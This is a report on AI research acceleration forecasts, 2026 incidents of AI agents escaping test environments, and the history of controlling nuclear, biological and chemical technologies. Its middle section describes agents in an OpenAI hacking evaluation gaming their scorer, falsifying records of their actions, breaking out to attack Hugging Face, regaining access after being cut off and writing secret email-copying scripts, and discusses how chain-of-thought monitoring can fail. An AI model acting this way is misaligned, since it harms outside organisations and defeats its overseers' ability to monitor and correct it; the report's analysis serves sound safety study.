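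Some of that gap arises because METR times people with general programming skills, and an expert who knows the particular code might be up to ten times as fast. This leaves a factor of about three or four unexplained. Naam's figures also don't rule out a doubling in the speed of research, since a system that fails one time in five can still help a researcher a great deal, as long as the researcher notices the failures. The system would have to be far more reliable before a company could leave it to work alone for a week.

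The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis is similarly limited as evidence. An announcement doesn't establish that a proof is correct. Michael Atiyah, a Fields medalist, announced a proof in 2018 that other mathematicians did not accept. Independent specialists have to check the proof, or someone has to write it out so that a computer can check every step. If a computer checks it, people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. If the proof is right, it is extraordinary evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, but much weaker evidence of what it can do in AI research.

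### Forecasts for 2027 and later

METR's report changed some forecasts sharply. Five days after it came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. They mean the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

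The group calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This is 80% of a doubling in multiplicative terms, since 2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.74. The same calculation on METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.2 to 2.4, and doubt about the 80% would widen that range further.

They then used several methods to forecast when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing promising experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave the middle of 2028. They also kept only the simulated futures from their existing computer model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The median arrival date in those futures was February 2027. It moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026.

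The February date deserves little weight. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the model's estimated chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4%. If something that unlikely happened, the model may well be wrong, and the few modelled futures that match the new figure could be wrong in other ways. The group acknowledged that it couldn't yet explain with confidence why the model had failed.

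The forecast based on research taste is more informative, but research taste is hard to measure. In the median future that matched the METR figure, AI systems already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that none of the tests that AI systems designed were useful. Supporters of the forecast could reply that the unreleased models are better than the public ones METR tested, which is true, but outsiders can't assess it.

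Large panels of researchers have given much later dates. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For the similar-sounding question of when every occupation would be fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. They also answered before companies had useful coding agents, and both questions include physical work that AI research doesn't require.

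For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities about AI self-improvement in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The researchers disagreed about when it would happen, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at companies. People at the companies see more of the evidence, but they may have joined because they expected AI to advance quickly. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems for internal use, and Anthropic's unreleased models fit that prediction.

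### What another year of data could show

If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace but doesn't increase it further, its models should gain about 29 points on the index over the next year. If the acceleration was temporary, they should gain about 15. If it was a jump followed by dprkay's gentler slope, they should gain about 25, which is probably too close to 29 to distinguish. A self-reinforcing loop should push the gain well above 29, with faster progress in the second half of the year. Companies would first need to add harder tests, because scores on saturated ones might rise more slowly even during an intelligence explosion.

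Records of real work would help to test Naam's view. The tasks that AI systems complete with 80% reliability at OpenAI would grow from 16 minutes to about two hours in a year if their length doubled every four months, as it has in METR's tests. An increase to only half an hour would suggest that test scores are a poor guide to research, while an increase to a full working day would be hard to reconcile with the view that the messiness of real work holds AI back.

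If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, hiring should change. A company that would rather lose all its researchers than its AI systems has little reason to compete for more researchers at enormous salaries. If companies are still doing so at the end of 2027, the forecast was probably wrong, unless governments or the companies themselves deliberately slowed development before then, which would leave the forecast untested.

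To test whether the loop can sustain itself, a company would have to stop adding people and chips and see whether progress kept speeding up. No company is likely to do this on purpose, but a chip shortage could test it roughly. Cunningham and his colleagues' estimate implies that progress would slow. Lifland and colleagues think that each extra index point now adds more to research speed than the last, and if this continues for long enough, progress would keep accelerating even without more chips.

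## Whether capable AI systems already slip out of control

In 2026, AI systems at several companies broke their developers' rules and got out of their test environments. There is little evidence that they resisted correction, and none that they kept any power once people noticed. How worrying this is depends on why the systems did it and how long people took to find out.

### The attack on Hugging Face

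In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent (a model that carries out many steps on its own, including running programs) some software with a known weakness. The agent has to exploit that weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

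Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them found a way to leave each other messages and reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher, found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on its servers and took passwords and some private data.

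Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and made the attack public on 16 July. OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July, when a security alert led it to agents that were taking over part of its own research computers. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

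OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Its technical report says agents left their first notes for each other in May, and an internal team saw some of this later that month. On 27 June an alert led security staff to the message board, but those on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity crashed the internal service they were using. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, though the leaders handling the repair didn't yet understand what the message board meant.

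### What the agents were after

METR inferred the agents' motives from about 1,300 records of their work, including chains of thought, which are the notes a model writes while working out what to do next. These notes don't always reveal what causes a model's behaviour, but many were blunt.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flags without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each flag and would fail them for cheating. METR found that the attack seemed to come mostly from the agents' attempts to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, this was the main motive of about 60, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts.

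The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had, without breaking into another company.

In their notes, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that refused to take part, and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it would mean manipulating a real person. But of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

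Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 7% of the records METR examined contained faked entries, though all the fakes it found were small tests. The agents were almost always trying to fool the automatic scorer and rarely people. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives a typical example of the worst cases involving people, in which an agent gave malicious code a misleading description.

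METR's team had only six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the investigation to a short period that excluded what the agents did to OpenAI's own computers after 13 July. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to these terms and asked for the kind of access that American investigators get after a plane crash.

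### Other cases

The table gives four other cases, with details from OpenAI's technical report, ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky*, a July Anadolu Agency report on Anthropic's tests, and Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

| Developer | When (2026) | What it affected | How it came to light | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May to early July | An internal software service, which agents used to exchange notes and reach the internet | A team noticed in May, and a security alert followed in June | OpenAI rebuilt the service after it crashed, but agents found another way in by 8 July |
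| OpenAI | 13 to 19 July | OpenAI's own research computers | A security alert on 19 July | OpenAI stopped the tests, rebuilt the affected systems and shut down the main model |
| Anthropic | From April | Three outside organisations | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Anthropic traced it to a miscommunication that had left internet access open |
| OpenAI | Autumn | Nothing, though an agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an outsider | OpenAI disclosed it on 18 November | The agent never ran the scripts |

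In *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, Cross (2026) also describes a case at Meta and a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In that study, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

OpenAI isn't sure why the agent wrote the email scripts. It suspects the behavior was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injections, which are hidden instructions that an attacker places in text the model will read.

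### Pursuit of a score, or badly run tests

Much of this fits the theory behind the fear of self-improving machines. The agents pursued the score itself and gathered access and resources along the way. In METR's sample of 100 agents, 66 cited a general interest in shared infrastructure or credentials as a reason for joining.

OpenAI also found that its training had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. During the run, the model searched more and more often for hidden files and grading code, and the training reinforced this behaviour. This is good evidence that today's methods don't reliably produce the goals developers intend.

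Other details fit the theory less well. The theory describes a system that chooses effective means to a stable goal, but these agents overlooked an easy perfect score and took on goals from agents they had never met. Some risked or ended their own runs to gather information that only other agents could use. An agent that thinks it has already failed has little to lose by doing this, but one that cared only about its own score would have no reason to help the others. OpenAI thinks the cooperation began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. This isn't very reassuring, since a crowd of agents that persuade each other to do things may be harder to predict than one agent with a fixed goal.

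The other reading is that the tests were badly set up and failed in ordinary ways. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario", in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents happened to coincide.

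Security specialists have tended to stress human mistakes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) criticises the company's monitoring and governance. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorts the year's headlines into four kinds of failure. He traces three to infrastructure weaknesses like those that school districts' technology offices already manage, while the fourth was a controlled study. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

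ITPro goes further and argues that the agents at both companies were doing what people had told them to do. This is fairly convincing for Anthropic's case, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. It doesn't fit OpenAI's case, because the agents were instructed to use only the specified weakness and warned that they would fail otherwise.

It is also only partly true that people found and stopped the systems. By the time Hugging Face cut the agents off, most of them had already stopped running, for reasons METR couldn't determine. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents with Hugging Face's help, nine days after the break-in began.

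The two readings are compatible. Poor configuration explains how the agents got out, but it doesn't fully explain why they tried or why so few of them held back. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considers the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

### Four degrees of losing control

People also disagree about these incidents because they mean very different things by "loss of control". Stuart Russell said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for well over a week in July, so the incident arguably meets that definition, but it doesn't meet the stricter one, which requires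 that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the systems. It helps to ask separately whether AI systems break rules, leave test environments, resist correction and hold lasting power.

There is strong evidence that AI systems break rules. Hundreds of agents did so in a single week, many after noting that their actions were not allowed.

There is also good evidence that AI systems have left test environments. OpenAI's agents defeated security measures to get out, which takes much more skill than using a connection that someone left open, as in Anthropic's case. Both kinds of escape can harm outsiders, but only the first shows that a system can overcome a barrier built to contain it.

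There is only weak evidence that the agents resisted correction, meaning that they acted to prevent people from stopping or retraining them. When Hugging Face cancelled the agents' access, some of the remaining agents decided to wait, or told the others that the access no longer worked. One considered getting new credentials. Agents often evaded automatic security checks, but apparently because the checks blocked their next step. On 19 July, agents used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. That is the closest thing to resistance in OpenAI's account, though the agents may have treated the lost access as one more obstacle to their task. METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

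There is no evidence that AI agents have gained lasting power. Agents briefly had full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI took it back and rebuilt it. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main model. Four days later it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed, which suggests poor record-keeping more than a struggle for control.

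These incidents should still make future resistance seem more likely. To avoid being shut down, a system would need to find weaknesses, gain access, coordinate with copies of itself and falsify records. Agents have now done all of these to some extent, though they don't seem to have been trying to stay in control.

### Reading the systems' reasoning

An agent that never resists correction may be harmless, or it may resist once it could succeed. Reading its chain of thought is one of the few ways to tell the difference. This would probably have worked in July, when the agents tried to falsify the records of their actions but did little to disguise their reasoning. OpenAI later found plenty of evidence of cheating in that reasoning, which nobody had read in time. OpenAI says it is now putting much more computing power into automatic monitoring of its models' reasoning.

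Developers may lose the ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, calls this a "fragile" opportunity. The reasoning may drift away from ordinary language if developers reward models only for results, and future models may reason without writing anything down. The same year, OpenAI researchers found that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. When Anthropic slipped hints into test questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where the model used it.

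Those experiments used much older models, but the agents' notes in July 2026 were already hard to follow. One reads, "sacrificing now yields oracle for team, but forfeits our chance?" METR's investigators often couldn't interpret such passages without a lot of context.

Most of the records were also far too long for people to read, often running to many millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and one summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but said they might not have noticed if it had. Anyone who hopes to control AI systems by having other AI systems monitor them will face the same problem.

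*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI systems can do. The delay in July supports this, although OpenAI could have shortened it considerably by acting on its own alerts. Future systems may leave less evidence. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

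### What would change the picture

Developers could test the two readings by repeating the evaluation with solvable tasks, a permitted way to give up and an easy way to report problems to a person. Some of the agents in July reasoned that they had no way to alert anyone, though they didn't look for one. The design of the tests would explain most of what happened if newer models hardly ever broke out under these conditions, and very little if they broke out about as often as before.

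An escape with all the normal safeguards switched on would also be strong evidence against the view that these were just badly run tests. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the July activity as unsafe. METR thought those safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it wasn't asked to check.

It would be much more alarming if agents began aiming their deception at people, or acted to keep running after learning that someone meant to stop them. A single clear case, in a system that nobody had trained or instructed to behave that way, would provide the evidence of resistance that is now missing. It would be somewhat reassuring if agents had many chances to do this and there was no sign of interest in it in their readable reasoning.

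Detection times are easier to measure. About ten weeks passed between the first note in May and the day OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. Companies can probably keep treating such behaviour as a security problem if they start catching it within hours, but there will be little reason to trust their assurances if outsiders keep finding out first.

Investigators could also look for the cause in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that METR wants outsiders to check whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's remedy would work. If OpenAI stopped rewarding the cheating and it disappeared even from the longest and hardest tasks, the problem would look like one that engineering can solve. But if the cheating came back in a less visible form, as it did when OpenAI's researchers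 penalised a model's written thoughts, people who fear losing control would have a much stronger case.

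## Whether earlier dangerous technologies were brought under control

If developers can't train AI systems to stop breaking out, somebody may have to restrain the developers. People have kept some dangerous technologies rare, delayed others, and completely failed to control a few. That record is more mixed than people often suggest when they say restraint is hopeless because nobody has ever stopped a useful technology.

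### The physicists who tried to keep fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in England, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew that uranium could split. He patented it the next year and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study by Katja Grace, concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

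In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that chemists in Germany had split uranium. A chain reaction would work only if each split nucleus released enough neutrons to split at least one more, so Szilard and his friends tried to keep the number of neutrons secret. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, they came very close to succeeding. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist in New York, first answered "Nuts!" to the idea, but later held back his paper because the majority wanted him to. Two prominent British physicists and a rival laboratory in Washington agreed to cooperate. Under the plan, journals would still receive papers and record their dates, so nobody would lose credit for a discovery.

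Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to withhold its results. They had heard of the plan only from refugees with little standing, they needed publications to raise money, and a news report had wrongly suggested that Americans had already published the result. Joliot cabled, "My opinion is to publish now." His team's paper appeared on 22 April 1939 and prompted official research in Britain and Germany.

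When any one of several groups can publish, the most optimistic group decides for all of them. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. If ten laboratories each have a 90% chance of holding back, there is a 65% chance that at least one will publish.

Szilard had more success persuading physicists to keep fission research secret in 1940, when war had made them more willing. Fermi's group had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for building a reactor, and they reluctantly kept the result to themselves. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly and tried to use heavy water instead, which they never had enough of. A committee of physicists was soon vetting every American paper on fission, without government help. But the lack of papers was a clue for the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov,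 who noticed in 1942 that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin about it.

MIRI judges that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, though this may not have mattered much because the Germans were far behind for other reasons. Szilard had also helped start the American project by joining Albert Einstein in warning President Roosevelt that a bomb was feasible. Although he feared the weapon, he was more afraid that only Germany would have it.

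### Whether a bomb could burn the air

In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, a colleague of Szilard's, noticed that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth. It might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and the heat from that might fuse more, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Arthur Compton, a senior scientist on the project, called this "the ultimate catastrophe" and thought it better to let the Nazis win than to risk it.

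The physicists soon calculated that the bomb couldn't ignite the atmosphere. Teller and two others set out the full argument in report LA-602, which the Institute of Physics, Polish Academy of Sciences dates to April 1946, nine months after the first test. They compared how fast burning air gains energy from nuclear reactions with how fast it loses energy, mainly as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. The fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Whenever they were unsure of a number, they chose the value that made ignition most likely, and they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react every time they collided.

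Even then, the radiation losses exceeded the energy gained from the reactions at every temperature. The margin was smallest, a factor of about 1.6, at a temperature that only a bomb far bigger than any then planned could produce in enough air. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that radiation losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions". The physicists still recommended more work because their argument was complicated and they had few experiments to base it on.

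Ord objects that secrecy prevented anyone outside the project from checking the calculation, and that the people who did check it wanted the bomb to work. He also cites the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test, which yielded three times the 5 megatons American weapons scientists expected because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. A threefold error would have more than used up a margin of 1.6. The comparison is a little unfair, since that margin already included pessimistic assumptions and applied to a bomb nobody could build. The blog post *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* defends the physicists and quotes Hans Bethe, who had helped do the calculations, as saying that he didn't even think about the danger while watching the first test.

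The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. The source of that number is unclear, and Bethe thought the chance was zero. Even a 1% risk of an AI takeover, well below Paul Christiano's estimate for the next year, would be over 3,000 times Compton's limit.

Manhattan Project physicists could settle whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere because they understood how hot gases lose energy. Nobody has equations for what a system much more capable than people would do, so AI developers can't rule out a catastrophe with a calculation like the one in LA-602.

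### The offer to give up the bomb

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb and negotiate joint control of it. Churchill refused. Ord thinks, in hindsight, the plan had little downside, because Soviet spies had already passed on the main secrets.

After Hiroshima, ideas like Bohr's became official American policy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how a group of experts led by Robert Oppenheimer doubted that inspectors alone could stop governments from cheating. They proposed that an international authority should own all the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. It would spread these plants among many countries, so that none would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would eventually hand over its bombs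 too.

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented a harsher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He said the choice was "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). He wanted swift punishment for violators, with no country able to veto it, and a survey of Soviet uranium resources at the start. Five days later Andrei Gromyko made a Soviet counterproposal, under which every country would destroy its bombs within three months and the veto would stay.

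Both plans would have left no country with the bomb, but they differed over who would take the first risk. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to reveal where its uranium was while the United States kept its weapons and could still back out. Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union wasn't building a bomb. In December, ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

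Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. A better plan might therefore have failed too. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

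The episode still shows that a government with a monopoly on a decisive weapon can seriously consider giving it up, at least when the danger is obvious and a terrible war has just ended. Los Alamos National Laboratory also traces some of today's nuclear safeguards to the plan.

### Nine nuclear states, not twenty-five

In 1963, four countries had nuclear weapons. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, and that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

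The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, is part of the reason more countries don't have nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and to let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return they got help with nuclear power, and the five recognised nuclear states promised to work towards disarmament. Military alliances probably mattered as much. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Israel, India and Pakistan never signed the treaty, and North Korea signed it but later left and tested a bomb.

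Kennedy's forecast of the number of nuclear states may also have been too high. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes an earlier forecast in which he expected 10, 15 or 20 nations to have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. Only five had tested a bomb by then, and the treaty didn't exist yet. The treaty therefore can't explain the whole gap between his fears and what happened, though inspections and alliances probably made some difference.

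The treaty has done much less about the countries that already had the bomb. Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (SIPRI, 2026) counts about 12,187 warheads at the start of the year. That is far fewer than the roughly 70,000 of the mid-1980s, but they could still destroy most of the world's big cities. The report also estimates that the number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, while old warheads were being scrapped. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), states are relying on nuclear weapons more, reversing decades of effort.

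Nuclear arms agreements are weakening. New START, which limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and in May a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed for the third time in a row (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). Goodman blames a deadlock over Iran (*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, 2026). Six months later, Khotcholava found that countries were still divided over disarmament, proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy (*The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, 2026). Control through such agreements takes continual work and could still fail.

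### Whether people can forget how to build a bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi questioned the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. They interviewed dozens of weapons designers and concluded that much of what designers know isn't written down. Designers learn from tests and older colleagues which simplifications in a computer model are harmless and which will make the bomb fail. If governments stopped designing and testing for long enough, the people with that judgement would retire, and their successors would have to work much of it out again.

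MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that even well-informed countries found the bomb hard to build. Spies gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets took four more years to test a copy. The delay is weaker evidence than it seems, because they spent much of it producing plutonium. An experiment from the 1960s also weakens the argument. An American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a plausible design in about three years, though nobody built it.

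The later case of Fogbank, a material used in some old American warheads, fits the argument better. When the United States wanted to refurbish those warheads in the 2000s, it found that it could no longer make the material. The factory had closed, there were few records, and most of the people who had made Fogbank had left. Engineers spent years and tens of millions of dollars recreating it, partly because nobody had known that the original process depended on an impurity.

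Knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons can be lost, but only slowly, and the principles remain in textbooks. A country that had given up the bomb would probably need years to rebuild it, which would give other countries time to notice and respond.

### Biologists who stopped to think

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Berg had already postponed one of his own, which would have put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. As far as anyone knows, biologists complied.

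About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the pause with rules. Scientists would have to contain potentially more dangerous experiments more securely, using physical barriers and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. They agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines for everyone it funded. It gradually relaxed them as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe, and no epidemic has come from the research.

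Asilomar worked under favourable conditions. The field was small, most of its members depended on a few public funders, and there was hardly any money to be made yet. The pause lasted only seven months, and the biologists weren't giving up anything permanently. When a race to make insulin in bacteria began soon afterwards, researchers in San Francisco used a piece of DNA that the government hadn't yet approved for such work. They later said they had destroyed the results and started again. The organisers had also kept biological weapons off the agenda.

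The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons, but nobody is responsible for inspecting laboratories. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official sponsors, secretly expanded its programme after signing until tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, smallpox, plague and other diseases. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and many Western scientists believed them. The leak was confirmed only after a senior scientist had defected and the Soviet Union had collapsed.

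The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, has inspectors. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that member states had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013, but inspectors found out and said so publicly. Biological weapons are also harder to find, so inspection alone doesn't explain the difference between the two treaties. A biological weapons plant looks much like a vaccine plant, and a few grams of bacteria can grow into a dangerous quantity.

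### Edited babies and mirror life

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, hoping to protect them from HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade this, and the organisers of an international summit had called it irresponsible three years earlier. He worked with a small team and ordinary laboratory equipment, and the rest of the world learned about it after the girls were born.

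Scientists almost unanimously condemned He Jiankui for creating gene-edited babies. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China changed its criminal law to cover such experiments. Apart from a third child from the same project, nobody has confirmed the birth of another gene-edited baby. The rules failed to prevent the first case but may have deterred others. They will be harder to enforce if the technique becomes safe enough to sell. By late 2025, American start-ups were already raising money to study embryo editing.

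Scientists have tried to prevent the creation of mirror life before anyone can build it. The molecules of living things can be left- or right-handed, like gloves, and almost all life uses the same versions. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards making one, warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that few natural predators could eat it, so it might spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. They thought it was at least a decade away, and called on researchers not to make it and on funders not to pay for it.

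It is too early to call the effort to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria a success. But it avoids one half of David Collingridge's dilemma, that technologies are hard to control once they are established, because no company sells mirror bacteria and nobody's job depends on creating them.

### A treaty that worked, and a technology few people wanted

The clearest success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Refrigerators and spray cans contained chemicals called CFCs. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Industry resisted limits for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut CFC production.

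The Montreal Protocol put pressure on countries to join by barring members from trading in CFCs with those that hadn't. Rich countries paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. DuPont, the biggest producer, had been developing substitutes and could expect to sell them. Every country eventually joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals covered. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 state by about 2040. Violations could be detected by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

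People could still keep food cold after giving up the chemical restricted by the treaty, because substitutes were available. Superintelligence may not have a comparable substitute, although specialised systems like AlphaFold could provide some of the benefits people hope to get from it.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace also lists technologies that people passed up without any such agreement, including human cloning, geoengineering and new recreational drugs. Scientists have cloned dogs, horses and monkeys since Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, but nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. Many countries ban human cloning, most people find the idea repellent, and cloning fails so often in animals that trying it on humans would be cruel.

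A sceptic could say that we can learn little about AI from cloning, because a country that refuses to clone people loses nothing by it. Grace partly anticipates this objection, arguing that genetic changes to humans could make a country more competitive, yet countries barely pursue them and have not needed to coordinate. But a government would have to wait twenty years for such children to grow up, while a company can earn money from an AI model within weeks of training it. People can also refuse a technology when they shouldn't. In one case on Grace's list, American regulators effectively blocked human trials of vaccines against a common group of streptococcus bacteria for decades, though these bacteria kill about half a million people a year.

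### How AI compares

The table compares AI with four of these cases. The entries are rough judgements, and several draw on Zaidi and Dafoe's list of ways AI differs from nuclear technology.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Edited babies | CFCs | Most capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Few, apart from skill | Few, apart from skill | Few | Advanced chips |
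| Visibility | High for plants and tests | Low | Low until someone announces a birth | High, since air samples reveal cheating | High for big data centres, low for copied models |
| Profit | Very little | Very little | Possibly large later | Large, but substitutes were available | Enormous |
| Number of actors | Nine states | Unknown, probably few | Potentially many clinics | Few large producers | A few companies, with others close behind |
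| Ease of copying | Hard | Easy for anyone with a live sample | Fairly easy for experts | Fairly easy for a chemical firm | Very easy for anyone with the file |
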